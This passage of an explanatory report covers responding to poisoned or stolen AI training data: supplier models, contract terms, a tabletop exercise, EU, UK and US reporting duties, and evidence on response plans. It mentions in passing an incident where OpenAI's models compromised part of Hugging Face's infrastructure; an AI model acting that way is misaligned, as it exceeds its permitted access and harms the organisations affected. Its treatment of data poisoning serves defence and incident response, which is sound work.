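The bank should also run the replacement on its trusted test data and compare the results with those of the last model it trusts, if it has one. The new model can then score live payments for a few days without making decisions, while staff examine the cases where it disagrees with the fallback. The coalition advises restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and approval from senior managers at the main stages. Someone other than the engineer who rebuilt the model should run the final tests. OWASP gives this job to the head of a team that simulates attacks.

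### When the poisoned model belongs to a supplier

Suppose instead that the poison is in a language model the bank rents from a supplier. The bank can stop using the model, find out which of its decisions relied on the model, and switch to an alternative, but it cannot retrain the model or trace the poison to its source.

If a customer uses a model over the internet, OWASP recommends cutting the connection, disabling the code that calls the model and replacing the associated passwords and keys. A customer running a downloaded copy should take it out of service and check other systems for the same file.

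If the supplier's model was already poisoned when the bank fine-tuned it, going back to an earlier fine-tuned version will not help. The bank will have to repeat the fine-tuning on a clean version of the supplier's model, so it needs to keep its fine-tuning data, code and settings.

Once the supplier announces a repair, OWASP advises the customer to check the new version's signature or checksum, compare its behaviour with earlier results, and ask for a written statement of the repair and any remaining risk. The comparison requires test questions and answers from before the incident. The statement is only the supplier's account, but it gives the customer something to rely on if the problem returns.

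The coalition says that contracts must define each party's role in an incident but does not supply the wording. The steps above suggest what a customer should ask for:

| Contract term | Why the customer needs it |
|---|---|
| Notice of suspected poisoning within a fixed number of hours, with the affected versions and dates | To decide which past decisions to check |
| Numbered versions, and notice before any change | To tell whether a change in behaviour came from the supplier |
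| Access to old versions for an agreed period | To go back to a clean one |
| Preservation of logs and evidence, and a contact who answers at any hour | To investigate before records expire |
| The right to suspend use without penalty | To act before the supplier admits a fault |
| A written closure statement and access to test results | To decide whether to resume |

The rule on keeping versions also applies here, with *D* as the time the customer or supplier would take to notice. A supplier that withdraws old versions after a month leaves its customers in the same position as the bank with its four-week limit. Most small customers cannot negotiate terms with a large AI company, but they can compare standard contracts before buying and keep a second supplier or a manual procedure ready.

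Contracts with firms that supply labels or data need similar terms. The bank in the nine-week example would want the review firm to record which employee set each label, keep those records for at least as long as the bank keeps its model versions, and hand them over when asked.

### A 90-minute exercise

The bank could rehearse the plan around a table with the people named in it: the analyst on duty, the engineer, the incident commander, the head of fraud operations, a lawyer and someone from communications. A facilitator would read out one event at a time and let the group respond to each.

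| Time in the story | What the team learns | What it must decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 9:00 | Fourteen customers dispute payments at one online electronics shop. The model scored them all as safe. | Is this an incident, and who can declare one? |
| Saturday, 9:30 | The next retraining starts at 2:00 on Sunday. The incident commander does not answer the phone. | Who can pause retraining and deletion, and how? |
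| Saturday, 11:00 | The model's overall accuracy has not changed for a month. | Should the team stand down? |
| Saturday, 14:00 | One account at the review firm labelled 300 of the shop's payments as legitimate. The oldest label is eleven weeks old. | Which kept versions are clean, and which other models used these labels? |
| Sunday, 10:00 | The review firm says that the employee has left and that it deletes its logs after 30 days. | What can the bank demand under the contract, and what must it save today? |
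| Monday, 9:00 | A rebuilt model catches 57 of 60 known frauds from the shop. A journalist calls. | Who approves the release, and who speaks to the journalist? |

The team could reasonably respond to Monday's result in more than one way. A miss rate of 5% may be lower than the fallback's, but the three misses could also mean that some poison remains. The team might release the model and send the shop's payments to human reviewers until the three misses have been examined.

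Participants should find the deputy's number, open the inventory, show where to pause the retraining and name the oldest version they could restore. The facilitator should time each step and not accept "we would look that up" as an answer. Anything the team cannot find or do becomes a task with an owner and a deadline, and the next exercise can begin by checking whether it is done.

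## What do laws and standards require?

Laws and standards can require an organisation to protect its training data, have a response plan and report incidents to the authorities. The main EU, UK and US texts that mention data poisoning are either voluntary or will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Those that already bind organisations may still cover its effects without mentioning it.

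### Protection of training data

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These are mostly systems used for the purposes listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or built into the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on its training data. The article names data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components.

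Article 15 lists "confidentiality attacks", which presumably include extracting training data through a model's answers, but it does not mention dataset theft. General security law more clearly covers the copying of a dataset from storage, because the thief may never touch the AI system.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and releases or uses it under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider, while a bank that buys one is a "deployer" with lighter duties. Article 15 does not cover the fraud model in the earlier examples, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

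Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

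According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their providers substantially modify them later. A credit model released in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from Article 15 for years, unless regulators decide that its regular retraining counts as a substantial modification.

The article also requires an "appropriate" level of protection without setting a measurable one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act considers a "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice helps them show that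 they comply, and ASIS International reports that the code calls for protection against unauthorised release, access or theft. These protections address model theft, and Article 55 does not mention data poisoning or dataset theft.

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required any organisation that handles personal data to keep it appropriately secure, including when the data trains a model. It doesn't mention data poisoning or dataset theft, but its definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration as well as unauthorised access. An intruder who changes customers' fraud labels therefore causes a personal data breach, even without copying anything.

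### Response plans

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have response and recovery plans for their computer systems and to test them at least once a year. The NIS2 Directive requires "essential and important entities", which are mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, to handle incidents and keep backups. Member states had to apply it through national law from October 2024. Neither law mentions data poisoning, so a bank could satisfy a careless auditor with a plan that restores the previous night's backup even if it contains poisoned records.

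The AI Act will add fewer planning requirements than its wording on poisoning might suggest. Article 15 requires measures to respond to attacks, but mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" only as one possible way to make a system robust. Providers of high-risk systems will also need written procedures for reporting serious incidents and a plan for monitoring each system after release. Steptoe reports that the Commission must publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. The plan may help a provider notice poisoning, but it need not explain how to repair the model.

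The UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* contains the clearest demand for a plan. DSIT published it in January 2025, a year after its survey of businesses using AI. The code says developers and operators of AI systems should "create, test and maintain an AI system incident management plan" and a recovery plan. It also calls for disaster recovery plans that account for attacks on AI and allow operators to restore a known good state. It lists data poisoning as something to look for in system logs, and says organisations should protect training data from unauthorised access.

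The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. The standard still requires an "incident management plan" and a recovery plan. Its requirements use the word "shall", but they bind a company only if a contract or a law makes them binding. Following the standard also does not automatically prove compliance with Article 15. Only standards that the EU has formally recognised for that purpose can create a presumption of compliance, and White & Case reports that many technical standards for high-risk systems are still in development.

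In the United States, guidance from NIST is also voluntary for private companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists data poisoning and the theft of training data among common security concerns, and calls for documented processes to respond to and recover from incidents. NIST revised its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, in April 2025. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a *Cyber AI Profile*, which treats securing AI systems separately from defending against attackers who use AI. A final version may have since replaced the draft.

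| Rule | Who it covers | Applies from | Does it name poisoning or dataset theft? | Does it require a response plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Poisoning; theft only as "confidentiality attacks" | Measures to respond, but no written plan |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Neither | No |
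| GDPR | Anyone handling personal data | May 2018 | Neither, but covers altered and stolen personal data | An ability to restore data |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | October 2024, through national law | Neither | Incident handling and backups |
| DORA | Financial firms | January 2025 | Neither | Yes, tested yearly |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems (voluntary) | January 2025; January 2026 | Poisoning, and unauthorised access to training data | Yes, for AI systems |
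| NIST's AI framework | Any organisation (voluntary) | January 2023 | Both | Documented processes |

The UK code is the best single text to build a plan around, even for organisations outside the UK. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework can supply the detail the code lacks.

### Reports to the authorities

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The trigger is harm, whether or not an attacker caused it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

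- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider that finds poisoned records before its model has harmed anyone therefore has nothing to report under Article 73.

It is unclear whether this duty has already started. Article 73 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A provider could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until then, and a regulator could answer that Annex III already makes clear which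 systems the Act means. The Commission's guidance does not settle the question, because only a draft from September 2025 existed when the amendment passed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the final version was still missing in late July 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

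Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft gives overwriting training datasets and modifying log files as examples. A team that first pauses retraining and copies the evidence, as a good plan for responding to poisoning requires anyway, is much less likely to break this rule.

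Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must instead report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment (ALLAI, 2025). Companies must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The limits of this duty are disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act covered the July incident in which OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but may not cover future incidents.

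The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A supplier that processes the data on a customer's behalf must inform that customer without undue delay. The European Commission has proposed relaxing the GDPR's rules as part of a wider package, but White & Case reports that the changes are still under negotiation.

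Operators of essential services must report significant incidents under NIS2, and financial firms must report major ones under DORA. NIS2 also covers banks, but they follow DORA's reporting rules instead. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected devices and software have also had a reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026) says the Act can cover mobile banking apps. This duty would apply to a poisoned model only if the poisoning affected the product's security.

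| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55, with its code | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
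| GDPR | Organisation in control of the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Essential or important entity | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report one month later |
| DORA | Financial firm | Major computer-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovery; fuller reports follow |
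| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report |

These periods generally run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so the weeks before anyone noticed the poisoning do not count. An organisation may learn of an incident before it is sure of the cause, so Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

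### A poisoned credit model

Suppose a bank releases its own credit model early in 2028. An intruder then breaks into the loan database and changes repayment records. After retraining, the model refuses 400 applicants it should have accepted. The bank discovers both the intrusion and the refusals at 9:00 on a Monday.

DORA probably sets the earliest deadline. Malicious access to a system that supports a critical service can make an incident major, and lending may well count as critical. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 13:00, its first report is due by 17:00 that day. The bank must also give notice under GDPR, because the intruder altered personal data and people lost loans as a result. That notice is due by 9:00 on Thursday.

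Whether the AI Act requires a third report depends on which applicants were refused. When a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 limits its reports on Annex III systems to breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft applies this limit to financial firms under DORA. It would count only significant interference with those rights "on a large scale". One example it gives is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. If most of the 400 applicants came from one minority neighbourhood, the bank should report within 15 days. If this happened in three countries at once, it could be a widespread infringement, which has a two-day deadline.

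If the refusals followed no such pattern, the bank would probably not have to file a report under the AI Act. This isn't certain, because the draft sets no numerical threshold for "large scale" and gives a single applicant wrongly refused a loan as an example of indirect harm. A cautious bank might send a short report anyway.

Whether the bank must report an attack also depends on how the false data arrived. Suppose a dishonest employee at a credit reference agency sent the bank false records through the normal channel. The bank's own security has not failed, so it may have no breach to report under the GDPR, and perhaps no major incident under DORA. If the refusals were also scattered, a poisoned model could deny loans to 400 people without the bank having to report it to anyone.

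A bank that bought the model would have to alert the supplier, which would then report the incident under the AI Act. If the supplier is a software company not covered by DORA, the rule limiting reports to fundamental rights breaches might not apply to it.

### A stolen dataset with no personal data

A sawmill with 40 employees trains a model to spot knots and cracks in planks, and a thief copies the 200,000 labelled photographs used to train it. The sawmill took years to collect them, and a competitor could use them to train a similar model in weeks.

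None of the rules in the table requires a report. The photographs show only wood, so the GDPR does not apply. NIS2 does not cover sawmills, and the company is neither a financial firm nor a maker of connected products. Its model is not high-risk, and even if it were, the theft did not make it malfunction. The draft guidance on Article 73 treats damage to property as serious when the owner can no longer use it as intended, but the sawmill can still use its photographs as before.

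If an electricity company instead lost a similar collection of photographs of its power lines, the theft would be an "incident" under NIS2, which covers the confidentiality of stored data. The company would have to report it only if it was significant, for example because it caused severe disruption or financial loss. A bank that lost a dataset of market prices might have to report the intrusion under DORA, whose reporting rules do not depend on whether the data is personal.

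The sawmill should also check that the dataset contains no personal data. The GDPR does apply if the thief also took a provenance record naming the employees who labelled each photograph. A list of names and plank numbers is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the sawmill would probably not have to notify the data protection authority, but it would have to keep an internal record of the breach. It should also read its contracts, because a customer who supplied some of the photographs may have a right to be told about the theft.

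## Do plans and rehearsals reduce the damage?

A response plan probably reduces the damage from an attack, but the most widely quoted figures measure other things, such as the average cost of a breach, how confident security leaders feel, or how many organisations had an incident.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare organisations of similar size in the same industry, some of which had a plan when they were attacked and some of which did not. Researchers would measure how long each organisation took to detect the attack and recover, and how much the attack cost. To judge rehearsals, they would also have to compare organisations that had practised their plan with others that had only written one.

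Recovery is especially hard to measure. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024*, only 12% of breached organisations said they had fully recovered, which IBM defined to include regaining customers' confidence. An average recovery time based on those 12% would leave out the slowest recoveries.

### IBM's breach costs

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) examined 600 organisations, all of which had had a breach, and listed 30 factors that raised or lowered the cost. Neither response plans nor exercises are among them. The closest factors are employee training, which IBM associates with a saving of $192,266, and offensive security testing, in which friendly attackers probe the defences, with a saving of $184,109. IBM still recommends testing response plans regularly. The report is yearly, so a dollar saving from tested plans that is attributed to IBM may come from a different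 edition.

The method would be a problem even if planning were on the list, because IBM compared each factor "in isolation" with the global average, and a company that trains its staff well probably does many of the other things too. The 21 savings on the list add up to $3.77 million, or 85% of the $4.44 million average breach cost. No company could avoid 85% of the cost by adopting all 21 factors, so the savings must overlap.

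Breach costs also vary by country. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of $11.5 million for American breaches, against $4.99 million worldwide. Unless IBM adjusts for country, a group with three more American companies in every hundred than another would have an average cost about $220,000 higher, roughly as much as the largest saving on the 2025 list.

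In IBM's 2024 figures, ransomware cost victims an average of $4.38 million if they involved law enforcement and $5.37 million if they did not, excluding ransom payments. A plan can include contacting law enforcement, but the victims who did so may also have been better organised in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

In the 2026 edition, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million. Baker Donelson, a law firm that runs exercises for clients, cites this difference as a reason to hold them. But a complicated breach would take longer and cost more whether or not anyone had rehearsed.

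Most of that time also passes before a response plan comes into use. In the 2025 edition, organisations that used no AI or automation in their security took an average of 212 days to identify a breach and another 72 to contain it. Those that used it extensively took 153 and 51 days. Identification took up about three-quarters of the total in both groups, and a list of whom to call could not shorten that period, although better monitoring could.

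IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) probably includes too few data poisonings for a useful comparison between victims with and without a plan. About 21% of its 602 breaches involved AI models or applications, which is roughly 126 breaches across every type of attack. The report puts the average cost of a model inversion attack at about $6 million, and Baker Donelson reports that data poisoning was also among the costliest attacks on AI. According to Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026), IBM again analysed 30 cost factors, and the largest saving came from building security checks into software development.

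### The same organisations, interviewed twice

DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) returns to the same medium and large UK businesses, and to the same charities with an income of at least £1 million, so it can establish whether a plan came before or after the harm. In summer 2025, 69% of the businesses had an incident response plan. Half of the businesses with written processes for managing incidents had tested them.

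To analyse change over time, Ipsos compared the first two interviews with each of 1,292 organisations. It weighted the businesses by size and sector. Another 2,138 organisations dropped out after one interview, and Ipsos adjusted for this using six characteristics, including size, earlier incidents and whether the organisation had a continuity plan. These steps make the sample more representative, but they do not match organisations that have a plan with similar organisations that lack one.

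The clearest result is that organisations tend to adopt plans after they have been harmed. Among those that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview, the rate of gaining a plan by the second was 2.8 times the rate of losing one. Among those with no incident, the ratio was 1.1. Some of the losses may not be real, because a new respondent may not know that a plan exists. IBM's 2024 report shows a similar pattern. Among breached organisations that intended to spend more on security, 55% chose response planning and testing, the most of any area.

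Harm also tends to recur. Of the organisations with a harmful incident before the first interview, 57% had another before the second, compared with 16% of those that had started with no incident. A simple comparison could therefore make plans look harmful. Suppose that plans have no effect at all, and that 80 out of 100 recently harmed organisations have one, compared with 60 out of 100 that had no incident. The 80 and the 60 are invented, but the rates of harm are DSIT's:

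| | With a plan | Of these, harmed in the next year | Without a plan | Of these, harmed in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recently harmed | 80 | 45.6 | 20 | 11.4 |
| 100 with no incident | 60 | 9.6 | 40 | 6.4 |
| Total | 140 | 55.2 (39%) | 60 | 17.8 (30%) |

Organisations with a plan would be a third more likely to suffer harm, even though the plan had no effect. The same bias could also hide a real benefit.

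DSIT also found that 34% of the organisations harmed the first time had only a harmless incident the second time. DSIT suggests that these organisations may have become more resilient, or that the later incident was less intrusive. Chance explains the change at least as well, because about 30% of organisations went from a harmless incident to a harmful one, and the total number harmed hardly changed (475 at the first interview and 472 at the second).

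The survey used to include better measures of damage. In the first three rounds, Ipsos asked how long organisations took to restore normal operations and what their incidents had cost. DSIT removed these questions in the fourth round to keep the interviews short. Its latest analysis over time breaks results down by type of organisation and by earlier incidents, but not by whether the organisation had a plan.

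Researchers could still use the old answers to check whether harmed organisations that had a plan at the first interview recovered faster or lost less by the second. Of the 1,292 organisations, 809 gave their second interview in the second or third round. If about 38% of them had been harmed by then, as in the full group, there would be roughly 300 cases. That would probably be enough to detect a large difference in recovery time, but a few enormous losses might obscure a difference in cost.

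### Plans that leaders do not trust

Sygnia, a company that helps organisations respond to attacks, surveyed more than 600 senior security decision-makers for its 2026 report. According to Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack*, 99% of organisations had a formal response plan, but 73% of the leaders said theirs would not be fully ready to carry it out under pressure if a significant attack came the next day. They gave several reasons:

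- 90% expected difficulty in coordinating the people who would have to act.
- 89% pointed to limited involvement by executives or the board.
- 78% said that blind spots in their monitoring could slow detection or investigation.
- 75% said that legal and communications staff slowed decisions down.

TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* also reports that only 33% rated their written plan highly effective. Most of these complaints are about who is allowed to decide what. A plan can settle that in advance, and a rehearsal can test it.

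"Fully ready" is a demanding standard that a careful leader might never claim to meet. Confidence is also a poor measure of preparation, because an exercise that exposes a team's weaknesses could lower its leader's confidence and still improve the team's response.

Sygnia's figures cannot show whether having a plan helps. If 99% of about 600 organisations have one, only about six are left for comparison. Of the organisations attacked in the past year, 47% had an operational shutdown, so a plan does not guarantee protection, but the shutdowns might have been longer without one. TechTarget claims that organisations that fix these weaknesses recover faster, but gives no recovery times.

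Some people Ipsos interviewed for DSIT named response planning among their more effective measures and considered phishing tests without follow-up less effective. Exercises may also be less effective if nobody fixes the problems they reveal.

### Security maturity and AI incidents

Kroll surveyed 1,000 security decision-makers in November and December 2025 and found AI-related incidents at 89% of organisations with very low security maturity and 54% of those with very high maturity. It concludes that strong security foundations "directly translate" into resilience.

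The 35-point difference does not show that maturity prevented incidents. More mature organisations may have bigger budgets, work in different industries or use AI differently. For example, 69% of them had a central AI platform with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. The order of events is also unclear, because Kroll asked about maturity and incidents at the same time. A manager whose company had just had an incident might rate its security lower. Kroll's announcement does not explain how it measured maturity.

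Maturity also covers much more than having a response plan, and the survey result is about whether an incident happened, not how much damage it did. Kroll reports that 27% of organisations had costs above $1 million from AI-related incidents, but its announcement does not break these costs down by maturity.

Mature organisations probably also notice more of their incidents, which could hide part of a real effect. At least 89% of the least mature organisations had an incident, assuming their reports were correct, so the true share is at most 11 points higher. If the most mature organisations noticed every incident, the true difference would be between 35 and 46 points.

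Undetected incidents could hide a much larger difference in the number of incidents, because an organisation that noticed one and missed nine counts the same as an organisation that had only one. However, if less mature organisations more often mistake ordinary faults for security incidents, the true difference is smaller than 35 points.

### From ordinary incidents to attacks on data

All these figures cover either ordinary incidents or AI incidents of many kinds. None measures the effect of an AI-specific exercise, or of a prepared response to real poisoning or dataset theft. The breaches at Fireworks AI and Mercor show what companies did after a theft, but not how a better or worse plan would have changed their losses. The case for AI-specific plans therefore rests on an analogy with ordinary incidents and a technical argument about what a repair requires.

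The analogy is fairly close for dataset theft, and the complaints in Sygnia's survey about slow decisions would apply equally. But a plan works only if the evidence exists. Smart Industry's *AI ‘governance gap’ persists across industries as security incidents continue to rise* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in Kiteworks' survey could not produce a complete record of AI access to data within one business day. Even a fast response can only limit further harm, because the organisation cannot take back the stolen copy.

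For poisoning, the analogy holds for authority and communication but is weaker for detection and repair. Let *v* be the loss per day while the poisoned model is in use, *D* the days until someone notices, *C* the days from then until containment, and *R* the cost of repair. The total loss is

*L* = *v*(*D* + *C*) + *R*

Suppose a poisoned fraud model costs the bank €10,000 a day and nobody notices for 63 days. If a rehearsed plan cuts containment from ten days to two, it saves €80,000 of the €730,000 the bank would otherwise lose, or about 11%. Noticing the poisoning 28 days earlier would save €280,000. These numbers are invented, but faster containment will save only a small share of the loss whenever detection takes much longer than containment, as it did in IBM's breaches.

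The earlier calculation of whether a plan is worth its cost assumed that a few extra pages on poisoning, costing €2,000 a year, would prevent a quarter of a €400,000 loss. On that assumption, the pages are worth paying for if the yearly chance of an attack is above 2%. If they prevented only 11% of the loss, the chance would have to be above about 4.5%.

The technical argument is strongest when applied to the cost of repair. Rehearsal cannot replace the old model versions and provenance records that the bank needed in the nine-week example. This is a good reason to keep those versions and records, but a weaker reason to write a separate playbook, since a capable engineer with good records might manage without one.

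Eric Hulse of the security company Command Zero goes further, telling TechTarget that a response plan last updated before the organisation deployed an application connected to a language model "describes a threat environment that no longer exists". That is an exaggeration, because the phone numbers, decision rights and legal contacts in an old plan can still be correct. The sections on evidence and recovery are the most likely to need rewriting.

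Researchers could measure the value of rehearsals with a drill, which would be more practical than waiting for real attacks. If poisoning affected 2% of organisations a year, a trial with 1,000 of them would produce only about 20 cases a year, or ten each among those that had rehearsed and those that had not. For a drill, researchers could choose half of 40 teams at random to rehearse, then give all 40 identical copies of a training system with poisoned data. They could time how long each team took to stop the retraining, find the false labels and restore a clean model. To test detection as well, they could give some teams a system with clean data, without telling any team which version it had.
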